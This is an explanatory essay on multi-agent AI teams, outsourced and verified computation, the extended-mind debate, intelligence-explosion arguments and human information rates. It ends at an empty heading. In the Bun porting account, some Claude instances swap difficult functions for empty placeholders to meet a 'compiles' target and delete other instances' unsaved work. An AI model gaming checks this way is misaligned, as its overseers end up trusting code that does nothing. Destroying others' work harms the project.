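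A right answer among 500 is useful only if a person or a program can recognise it. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but most checks are less reliable. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones, and one attempt in a thousand is correct. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 999 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has only a 9% chance of being correct. Making more attempts doesn't improve that figure, but a stricter set of tests would.

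Without a checker, the instances can vote, but the most common answer may not be the right one. A large vote will almost always be right if 40% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. But if 30% reach the right answer and 45% make the same mistake, the vote will almost always be wrong, and adding voters makes this more certain. Voting also works badly for essays and long programs, because two attempts rarely match.

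*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on agents, which are model instances that work in steps and use tools such as web search. In one setup, several agents worked on a task separately, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them or selecting among them. These teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, while a single agent with the same total budget succeeded on 46.6%.

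### Teams with a fixed budget

The same experiment also tested teams whose members communicate. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the setups had the same tools and instructions, and the same budget for reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. A team therefore had to divide among its members what a single agent could spend alone. Besides the independent agents, there were three kinds of team:

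- decentralised: the agents debate with each other in rounds
- centralised: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks and checks the results
- hybrid: an orchestrator leads, but the agents can also message each other

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | −35% |
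| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −70% |

Averaged over all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and runs out of budget before it has covered enough. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the material and craft the wall. This leaves nothing useful to divide, but centralised teams still assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent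 could already see, and used their tokens on messages about the task.

The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With 4,800 tokens in total, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, or about 30 tokens per turn. They also tested larger teams of up to nine agents, and one of Google's older models did best with seven.

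The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work that mistakes cause while the agents are running, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% for a single agent to 63% for independent agents.

Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves a team less to add, and the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But decentralised teams still helped slightly on Workbench, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each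 combination covered only 20 tasks, so the small differences there may be due to chance.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it excludes what people mostly use teams for, which is to spend more tokens in the same time. Kim and colleagues show that dividing a fixed amount of reasoning usually doesn't help unless the task divides well. They don't measure how much a team gains when every member has a full budget, which a company with idle chips would want to know. The difference resembles the one between Amdahl's law, which holds the total work fixed, and Gustafson's, which lets it grow with the number of processors.

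### What developers report about their teams

Developers have published their own results for that situation, though without the same controls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that sends out other agents to search for information at the same time. According to ZenML's summary, *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better on research tasks than Claude Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal evaluation. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

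These figures suggest that much of the benefit came from using more tokens, and that the team was a way to use them quickly. They don't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens and as much time as it needed. Research also suits a team of agents, because searches on different questions rarely depend on each other.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a model to direct sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* reports that it can manage up to 100 of them through 1,500 coordinated steps. The sub-agents' weights stay fixed during training, and only the model directing them learns. jianyuh (2026) explains that this makes it easier to tell which decisions led to success.

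Training has to keep the orchestrator from doing everything itself in sequence, and also from creating useless sub-agents just to earn a reward for parallel work. The reward therefore covers running sub-agents at the same time, having them finish their subtasks, and getting a good final result. According to Prompt Engineering Guide, a website about using language models, training counts only "critical steps", those on the longest branch of the work. Suppose the orchestrator takes 5 steps and then starts ten sub-agents that need 20 steps each and one that needs 60. The total is 265 steps, but only 65 are critical, and this is the job's serial depth measured in agent steps. Splitting the 60-step branch among more sub-agents reduces that number, but adding sub-agents to the shorter branches doesn't.

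On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, Moonshot AI reports 60.6% for a single agent, 74.9% for a single agent that manages its context, and 78.4% for the swarm. Managing one agent's context therefore provided about 14 of the 18 points the swarm gained over the single agent. On WideSearch, which requires finding many separate facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

The company also claims a speedup of up to 4.5 times over a single agent, according to AlternativeTo's *Chinese AI model Kimi k2.5 launches with parallel agent swarm*. If 100 sub-agents produced that gain, then by Amdahl's law about a fifth of the work still ran in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that outsiders can't reproduce the training from what Moonshot AI has published. The survey also lists 300 sub-agents and 4,000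 steps for the later Kimi K2.6, but only as a product claim.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, gives more modest results. It measures how many sub-agents a model keeps running at once and how much time this saves compared with running the same steps one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some of the extra sub-agents presumably waited for others or repeated their work.

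Teams of agents building software show a similar limit. In tests of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent uses the fewest tokens in a team of about eight. In larger teams, each agent uses more, so total token use grows faster than the team. The result concerns only token use, and a larger team might still finish sooner.

### Porting Bun

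Some work can keep far more than eight agents busy. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, was written mostly in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, the only engineer on the port, had instances of Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He set up about 50 workflows, which are automated loops that hand out tasks, collect the results and have other instances review them. At peak, 64 instances ran at once. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

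This is a developer's own account. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. This fits Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version, but it doesn't confirm the time or cost.

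The work divided well mainly because the old program already specified the new one. Sumner wanted the Rust code to have the same structure and behaviour as the Zig code, so an instance could translate one of Bun's 1,448 Zig files without waiting for the others.

He also settled the common questions before the translation started. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the result became a written guide. A separate workflow went through the whole program, determined how long each piece of data stays in memory, and recorded the answers in a shared table. Rust requires this information and Zig does not. Without these documents, the instances would have had to agree on answers as they worked, or would have answered the questions differently. He tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

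Checking was easy to divide too. The Rust compiler's first run on the code produced about 16,000 error messages, which the workflow sorted by package and file and divided among the 64 instances. Bun's tests, which included more than a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. For each instance that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes. They received only the changes, not the author's reasoning, because an instance tends to approve its own work.

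Other parts had to happen in order, although many instances could work within each stage. The code had to compile before it could run, and it had to run before the tests could give useful results. Translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, so most of the 11 days went on the later stages.

The instances also interfered with one another's work. Two minutes into the full translation, several of them ran commands that set aside or deleted other instances' unsaved changes. Giving each one its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and had the instances share four copies. Later, a single slow search blocked the disk for minutes.

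Writing speed was probably not the main constraint. The instances wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 730 per second in total. If all 64 had run the whole time, each would have averaged 11 tokens per second, far slower than one instance can write. They must have spent much of the time reading, waiting for tools or not running at all. Still, a single instance writing 100 tokens per second without a pause would have needed 80 days to produce the same output.

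Even these unusually good checks had gaps. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some instances replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing, so he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds. The finished version passed every test but introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction that Zig always carries out was missing from the final Rust version because Rust removes that type of check from release builds.

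Anthropic says that individual developers there translated ten code packages into new languages within a month, and gives Bun as an example. Each translation had an existing program to copy, so these cases are weak evidence of how well 64 instances would design a new program, where one early decision can change what everyone else should write.

### What instances cannot share cheaply

All instances of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge. They differ in what they have read and worked out since they started. To pass this on, an instance has to write it down, and the others have to read it. If 64 instances each have a context of 100,000 tokens, they hold 6.4 million tokens in total, 25 times as many as Kimi K2.5 can take in at once. Each instance can therefore receive only a small part of what the others have read and worked out.

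Teams deal with this by sending summaries. Kimi K2.5's sub-agents keep their own contexts and return to the orchestrator only what seems relevant. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but a sub-agent may leave out a detail that only the orchestrator could have recognised as important. A single agent doesn't have this problem while its whole history fits in its context. Kim and colleagues call the loss a "coordination tax", and cite earlier work in which agents' views of a situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

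Reading also takes a lot of computation when many instances do it. The Bun port used about 78 billion tokens of input, 113 times as many as the instances wrote. For 92% of the input tokens, the system could reuse stored results from an earlier reading of the same text, which takes much less computation than processing it again. This works only when the inputs start in exactly the same way, because two instances that read the same document after different conversations have different intermediate results for it.

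Kim and colleagues suggest that instances might one day exchange their internal results directly instead of writing text. They would not have to put everything into words, but they would send much more data over the network. For Llama 3 70B, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes as text but 33 gigabytes as stored results. Sending those results over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link takes two-thirds of a second, which is acceptable once but not after every step.

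Lessons learned during a task are harder to spread than facts. A person who discovers that a tool is unreliable remembers it on the next job, but an instance loses the discovery when its context ends, unless somebody records it. Training could put the lesson into the weights that all instances share, but that means collecting examples, running updates and loading the new weights everywhere. In the Bun port, Sumner spread lessons by hand. He read the instances' output, noticed recurring mistakes and changed the workflow's instructions, so that every instance started after that had the correction in its context.

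## Computation an agent asks others to do

In the Bun port, the instances of Claude did not have to work out for themselves whether their Rust code was valid. They ran the compiler, an ordinary program, and read its error messages. This is outsourced computation: computation that an agent requests from a machine, program or person other than the hardware it runs on. Because of it, an agent can use far more computation than its own hardware performs, but every request has a cost:

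- time for an outsourced job = stating the request + waiting + reading the answer + checking it

Outsourcing saves time if this total is less than the time the agent would need to do the job alone. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 philosophy paper by Clark and Chalmers, cites an example from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Players of the video game Tetris rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Even if the screen rotated shapes instantly, the player would still need those 200 milliseconds to make the request, so outsourcing could be at most five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, with the request as the serial part.

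### Short requests for large computations

A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOP to write one token, so writing a 500-token program takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If that program runs for an hour on 1,000 rented H100s at 40% of their peak rate, the cluster does 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 20 million times as much. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $2,000.

A tool can be useful even when it does less arithmetic than the model. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. The model uses that many FLOP to write 14 tokens, but it would need more than 600 years to work out the product in writing, at one token per operation and 100 tokens per second. A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, does the same operations directly on the processor.

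The model still has to write the request and read the answer. At 17 bits per token, 500 tokens hold about a kilobyte, while the two matrices contain 200 million numbers. Writing out those numbers at one token each would take 23 days. The request can be short only if the matrices are already in a file that the interpreter can open, or if a short program can generate them. The product has another 100 million numbers, about 400 times as many as Kimi K2.5 can read at once, even at one token per number. The model therefore has to request something smaller, such as the largest entry, which means that what it will need has to be determined in advance. Outsourcing increases the total number of operations greatly, and far more than it increases the information that can affect the model's next step.

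Waiting matters most when requests depend on each other. A thousand two-second calls take about 33 minutes when made one after another, but if they are independent, they can run at the same time and all finish in about two seconds.

A model that delegates computation still has to do some of the work itself. Suppose it has to plan shifts for 200 nurses and calls a solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying a list of rules. The solver may try millions of combinations, but the model has to write the rules. If it leaves out the rule against working a morning shift straight after a night shift, the solver can return a schedule that satisfies every listed rule but still assigns those shifts back to back. The model also has to detect the error and choose the next request.

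Tools can make answers more reliable as well as faster. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, plus the additions. If a model gets each product right 99.9% of the time, it gets all 400 right only 67% of the time. With an interpreter, it only has to copy 40 digits correctly, and at the same error rate it succeeds 96% of the time. A fair test gives the same model the same questions and token budget, with and without the tool. Otherwise the improvement may come from extra tokens, as much of the gain Anthropic reported for its teams of research agents probably did.

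### When checking is cheaper than doing

An agent gains nothing by outsourcing a computation if it has to repeat the work to trust the result. But many answers are much easier to check than to find.

Matrix multiplication has an especially simple check, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds. A worker receives the matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, which should equal *A* × *B*. The client then does the following:

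1. Pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two final lists differ.

Multiplying a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns by a list takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations. Each round needs three such multiplications, so twenty rounds take 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 170 times fewer than the full product.

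A correct *C* always passes, and each round catches a wrong one with probability at least one half. To see why, suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*. If the other entries of *r* are held fixed, changing the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the two final results by different amounts, so they can agree for at most one of the two values. The chance that a wrong *C* passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or just under one in a million.

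For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the worker returns 51 instead of 50, a client using *r* = (0, 1) gets (22, 50) from *A* and *B* but (22, 51) from *C*, and rejects the answer. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so the client misses the error. The client would catch it with two of the four possible lists.

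The test also works against a dishonest worker, as long as the client picks *r* after receiving *C*, so that the worker can't prepare. The test assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes even correct results differ slightly, so the client has to allow a small tolerance, and errors smaller than that can pass.

On a real chip, the check also saves less time than the operation count suggests. An H100 at its peak rate multiplies the two matrices in about 2 milliseconds. The check has to read all three matrices, which total 600 megabytes at two bytes per number. Reading them takes about 0.18 milliseconds, even if the check tests all 20 lists in one pass. Memory bandwidth therefore reduces the advantage from 170-fold to about 11-fold.

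### Certificates and interactive proofs

Some answers can be checked without repeating the work of finding them. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one in a network of 1,000 points may take an enormous search, but a program can check a proposed route just by confirming that it uses 1,000 existing links and visits each point once. Computer scientists call evidence like this route a certificate. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) describes the efficient checking of computations as central to whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

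Most everyday computations, such as running a simulation for a million steps, don't produce a short certificate by themselves. In an interactive proof, the client instead asks the worker a series of random questions about the computation. An honest worker can answer them all, but one that cheated will probably contradict itself. Early interactive proofs were impractical because they required the honest worker to do vastly more computation than the job itself. Goldwasser and colleagues designed one for workers with ordinary computers, whom they called "muggles" after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

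One way to check a worker's computation is to treat it as a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers. The worker first claims a certain output. The client asks random questions that reduce this claim to one about the previous layer, and repeats this until the claim concerns only the input, which the client can check directly. The gates' values at each layer are encoded as a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a worker who changes even one value will probably fail a check at a random point.

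For a circuit with *S* gates and depth *d* on an input of length *n*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that:

- the worker's time is at most a fixed power of *S*
- the client's time is *n* multiplied by a fixed power of *d* and log *S*
- a worker with a false answer passes with a probability of at most one half, however much computing power it has

The client can repeat the proof to make the chance of accepting a wrong answer as small as needed. The client has too little time to read the whole circuit, so a program must be able to generate the circuit from a short description.

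Serial depth therefore affects how quickly a client can check a result, as well as how quickly the job can run. A job with a lot of work but little depth, such as any problem in NC, can use many processors, and the client can check the result in little more time than it takes to read the input. With repeated squaring, the depth is nearly as large as the work, so this method saves the client no time.

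Goldwasser and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first was for projects such as SETI@home, which searches radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, that send pieces of a large computation to volunteers, any of whom could return false results. The second was for small devices that need help from larger machines, such as a door sensor that may be too weak to verify the digital signature on an access card and has to rely on a remote computer over a connection that an intruder could tamper with.

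### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, but informal ones leave out steps that a reader must fill in. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A model may try a million approaches before it finds a proof, but the proof assistant checks only the one the model submits. The client still has to trust the proof assistant's checking program. The client also has to read the statement of the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes.

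A client can also check a solution without understanding it. Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. A client who only needs to know whether the conjecture is true can stop once the solution passes a check, but one who wants to use the solution's ideas elsewhere still has to understand it, and no proof assistant shortens that step.

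### Requests with no cheap check

| Request | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | Freivalds's test | Small rounding errors |
| Find a route through every point | Follow the route | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Prove a theorem | Run a proof assistant | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Write a program | Run tests | Cases that the tests don't cover |
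| Show that no route exists | None known in general | Everything |
| Forecast an election | None before the vote | Everything |

A negative result is often harder to confirm than a positive one. Someone who finds a signal in a radio recording can point to it, but someone who reports that there is none has nothing comparable to show. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar example from the search for Mersenne primes, in which a volunteer could falsely report that a range contains none. They noted that checking the output of the known deterministic polynomial-time primality tests was not much faster than running the tests again.

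A client can check the work it receives by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose volunteers return a million results and the client repeats 100 of them. If 5% of the results are false, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. But if a single volunteer has hidden the one result that matters, the client will almost certainly miss it. The client can also give the same job to two workers and compare their answers, but this doubles the computation and fails when both workers make the same mistake, as two instances of one model often do.

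Advice, business plans and assessments of people are the hardest results to check, because there may be no agreed standard for a right answer. An agent that asks for them has to rely on the worker's record or its own judgement. The larger the outside machine, the less likely the agent is to notice a subtle error in work it could not have done itself.

### When outside computation belongs to the agent

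If an agent always has a tool and relies on it for nearly everything, it seems arbitrary to exclude the tool from the agent's abilities. Clark and Chalmers argue that this exclusion is sometimes arbitrary. They compare a Tetris player who rotates the shapes by pressing a button with a future player whose brain implant rotates them equally fast. Most people would count the implant's computation as part of the player's thinking. The button triggers the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. They conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, its location alone is no reason to call it something else.

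Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He wants to visit the museum too, so he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto's notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers, so Clark and Chalmers say he also had the belief before he opened the notebook. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there, although nothing inside his head would be different.

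Not everything a person can look up qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant
- he can get at the information easily
- he accepts what he finds automatically
- he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down

They were unsure whether the last standard is necessary. They thought the Internet would probably not count as part of most people's minds by these standards. A slow connection doesn't rule a resource out, since a person whose biological memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. Gertler separates the claim about processing, such as the work of a calculator that someone always carries, from the more contentious claim about Otto's beliefs. The claim about processing matters more for limits on computation.

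The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make two objections. The first is that the argument confuses causing with being a part, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A lamp affects how well someone reads without being part of the reader's mind, and Otto's notebook doesn't become part of his mind just because he and the notebook affect each other. For the second, *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) proposed that a cognitive state must involve content that it doesn't get from anything else. The words in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on their meaning, whereas a thought has its meaning without such agreement.

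Defenders answer that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of its role in a larger system that remembers and acts, not merely because he and the notebook affect each other. A neuron, similarly, is part of a mind even though it can't think. Defenders can also accept that a mind needs some content of its own but deny that every part of it does. When someone does long division in their head, for example, the digits they imagine also get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, complain that Andy Clark gives no real response to the coupling objection and little more than a hint of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both objections and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that it is logically possible.

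The lamp example shows that coupling alone is not enough to make an object part of a mind, but Otto's notebook does much more than a lamp because it stores the information that determines where he goes. Whether that makes it part of his mind depends on what we use the word "mind" for. We can estimate an agent's abilities without settling that question. A model can multiply the two matrices with an interpreter but not without one, whether or not we count the interpreter as part of the agent.

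The features of Otto's case are still a useful checklist for assessing a tool. An interpreter that is present in every session, responds quickly and makes few mistakes works much like a built-in ability. A rented cluster is available only while someone pays for it and the owner agrees, and a web search returns pages that the model shouldn't accept automatically. But the third feature, automatic acceptance, does not fit every tool an agent can depend on. A client that runs Freivalds's test on every matrix product it receives can use the worker's computation as safely as its own without trusting the worker.

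### Chollet and Yudkowsky on civilisation

François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for deep learning, used a similar picture of the mind to argue against an "intelligence explosion". This is the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines had left people far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

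Chollet, as quoted by Yudkowsky, argues that human ability lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Our "brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", he writes. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had few chances to use their ability. Today, people with very high IQs don't solve problems or gain power in proportion to their IQs. Chollet concludes that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit us. He says no individual could build an AI better than a human, because that takes a civilisation. An AI that improved itself would be improving one part of a larger system, and the other parts would soon limit the gain. As evidence, he says that science has advanced at a steady pace although its tools keep improving.

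Yudkowsky accepts that minds need surroundings but denies that the conclusion follows. Chimpanzees live in an environment too, yet humans became far more capable. He thinks we can learn little from the small advantage of the cleverest people, because all human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design, and none has been 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than the rest. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what human players had learned and passed on over generations.

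In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, because speech carries so little information between them, and that one better mind can therefore beat a much larger amount of brain.

Chollet's examples show that surroundings matter a great deal, but they do not show that a better brain would matter little. A child raised alone and a scientist have similar brains and very different surroundings. Measuring the brain's contribution would require changing the brain while keeping the surroundings the same, and the differences among human brains are small.

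Yudkowsky's examples have limits. Go has a few exact rules, so a program can play as many games as its hardware allows and learn from each result immediately. A program can't learn whether a drug is safe this way, because it has no exact rules for the human body. Kasparov's victory shows how poorly a crowd can coordinate on a problem that is hard to divide, but it was only one game. It also doesn't compare a lone brain with civilisation, because Kasparov had studied a long tradition of chess.

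### Using the same civilisation faster

Even if Chollet is right that most ability comes from civilisation, a machine can use that civilisation too, and can use parts of it much faster than a person can. A person reading 250 words per minute takes almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. A 70-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s at 40% utilisation could process the book's roughly 130,000 tokens in about six seconds, about 4,000 times as fast, ignoring the extra computation that long contexts require. The model can also copy what it has stored, while every new person has to learn from the beginning, as Yudkowsky points out.

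Laboratories, factories and clinical trials don't speed up when the agent reading their results thinks faster. Yudkowsky guesses that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold. He guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, might speed it up 50-fold.

Amdahl's law shows what the second guess requires. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments to finish. If they think a thousand times as fast, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the project still takes 20 days, so it is only five times as fast. To make it 50 times as fast, they would also have to cut the waiting to about two days. Yudkowsky expects them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. His guess is plausible if researchers can learn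 nearly as much from small experiments as from large ones, and too high otherwise.

So bottlenecks do limit the speed-up, as Chollet argues, but even the fivefold gain in this example would be a very large increase in the pace of research. Yudkowsky adds that capable agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and cites the long growth of the world economy as evidence that they often succeed. That growth took centuries, so it shows only that people can get around bottlenecks eventually. His stronger claim is that an AI able to design proteins could build its own machinery and stop depending on the human economy. This assumes that the AI wouldn't need a long series of slow experiments to do so.

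Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thinks a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up science. He also thinks science has been accelerating because each discovery provides tools for the next, and he expects better tools, rather than simulated people, to keep it accelerating.

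Chollet returned to the subject in March 2026, in posts that Noahpinion quotes, and compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since a nearly round ball can't become much rounder. He granted that machines would have greater speed and perfect memory, but said people could get most of these advantages from external tools. Smith disagrees because people working together have to put what they notice into words before anyone else can use it, whereas one machine can look for a pattern in all the data at once. He suggests that some fields may follow regularities too complicated for any person to grasp or explain, as human language seems to.

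External tools give a person more memory but no faster way to read it, so they don't remove the limit on how much information can affect a single step of thought. Smith has the better argument on this point. His claim about complicated regularities is more speculative, because language is his only clear example.

Some knowledge is also not recorded in any book or database. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its skill consists of many small techniques spread among its employees, who aren't always aware of using them. Even a fast machine can't read this knowledge until someone records it. Smith imagines workers wearing smart glasses and factories full of sensors, which would give an AI data it could use to suggest improvements. Many of these would fail when tried, and each trial would still take as long as making the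 product.

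## People and machines working as one system

Much useful knowledge exists only in people's heads, and someone usually has to answer for the result, so many jobs go to a person and a machine together. A hybrid is a system in which a person and a machine each do part of one task. There are four common arrangements:

- advice: the machine suggests an answer and the person decides
- review: the machine does the work and the person checks it before anyone uses it
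- delegation: the person sets a goal and the machine does the rest, including most of the checking
- direct neural link: electrodes carry signals between the person's brain and the machine

A doctor who looks at a model's diagnosis before making her own is taking advice. The Bun port was mostly delegation. A neural link changes only how a person and a machine exchange information, so people could combine it with any of the other arrangements.

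### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their simplest example is a fast typist copying a text:

- 120 words per minute × 5 characters per word = 10 characters per second
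- 10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation counts only one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist presses each key, because that doesn't change the text.

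Slow fingers don't seem to explain the result. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the scrambled cube before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. The American competitor Tommy Cherry studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. A memory champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at 5 bits per second.

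Psychologists have measured how fast people process information since the 1950s. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant number of bits per second. Fitts later applied the same idea to hand movements.

The table compares human rates with machine rates. The average typing speed, 51 words per minute, comes from The New York Times (2024), and the dial-up rate comes from The Transmitter. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* provides the figures for pointing devices. BCI stands for brain–computer interface, and Brainfingers is a headband that picks up electrical signals at the forehead.

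| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers headband | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Average typist | 4 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 5 |
| Computer mouse | 5 to 6 |
| Fast typist | 10 |
| Listening to a talk at 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Dial-up internet connection | 50,000 |
| Home Wi-Fi | 100 million |
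| One GPU's links within a GB200 rack | 7 trillion |

The rows for people count only information that a listener or reader could not have predicted, while the rows for machine links give their full capacity. A fairer comparison is with a language model that writes 100 tokens per second. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, the model produces about 400 bits per second, 40 times the rate of a fast typist.

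Ten bits per second is also a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's list includes an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, three times what their typing method gives for a talk. Angle prefers a range of 10 to 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter when a person instructs a machine or checks its work.

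The brain can do a lot of computation to produce a few bits of output. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits by choosing one, and may think for 20 minutes first. An approval carries at most one bit, but the person who gives it may have read a long document. The estimate therefore applies to how much a person can tell a machine per second, not to how much thought goes into each choice.

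### What a faster link would change

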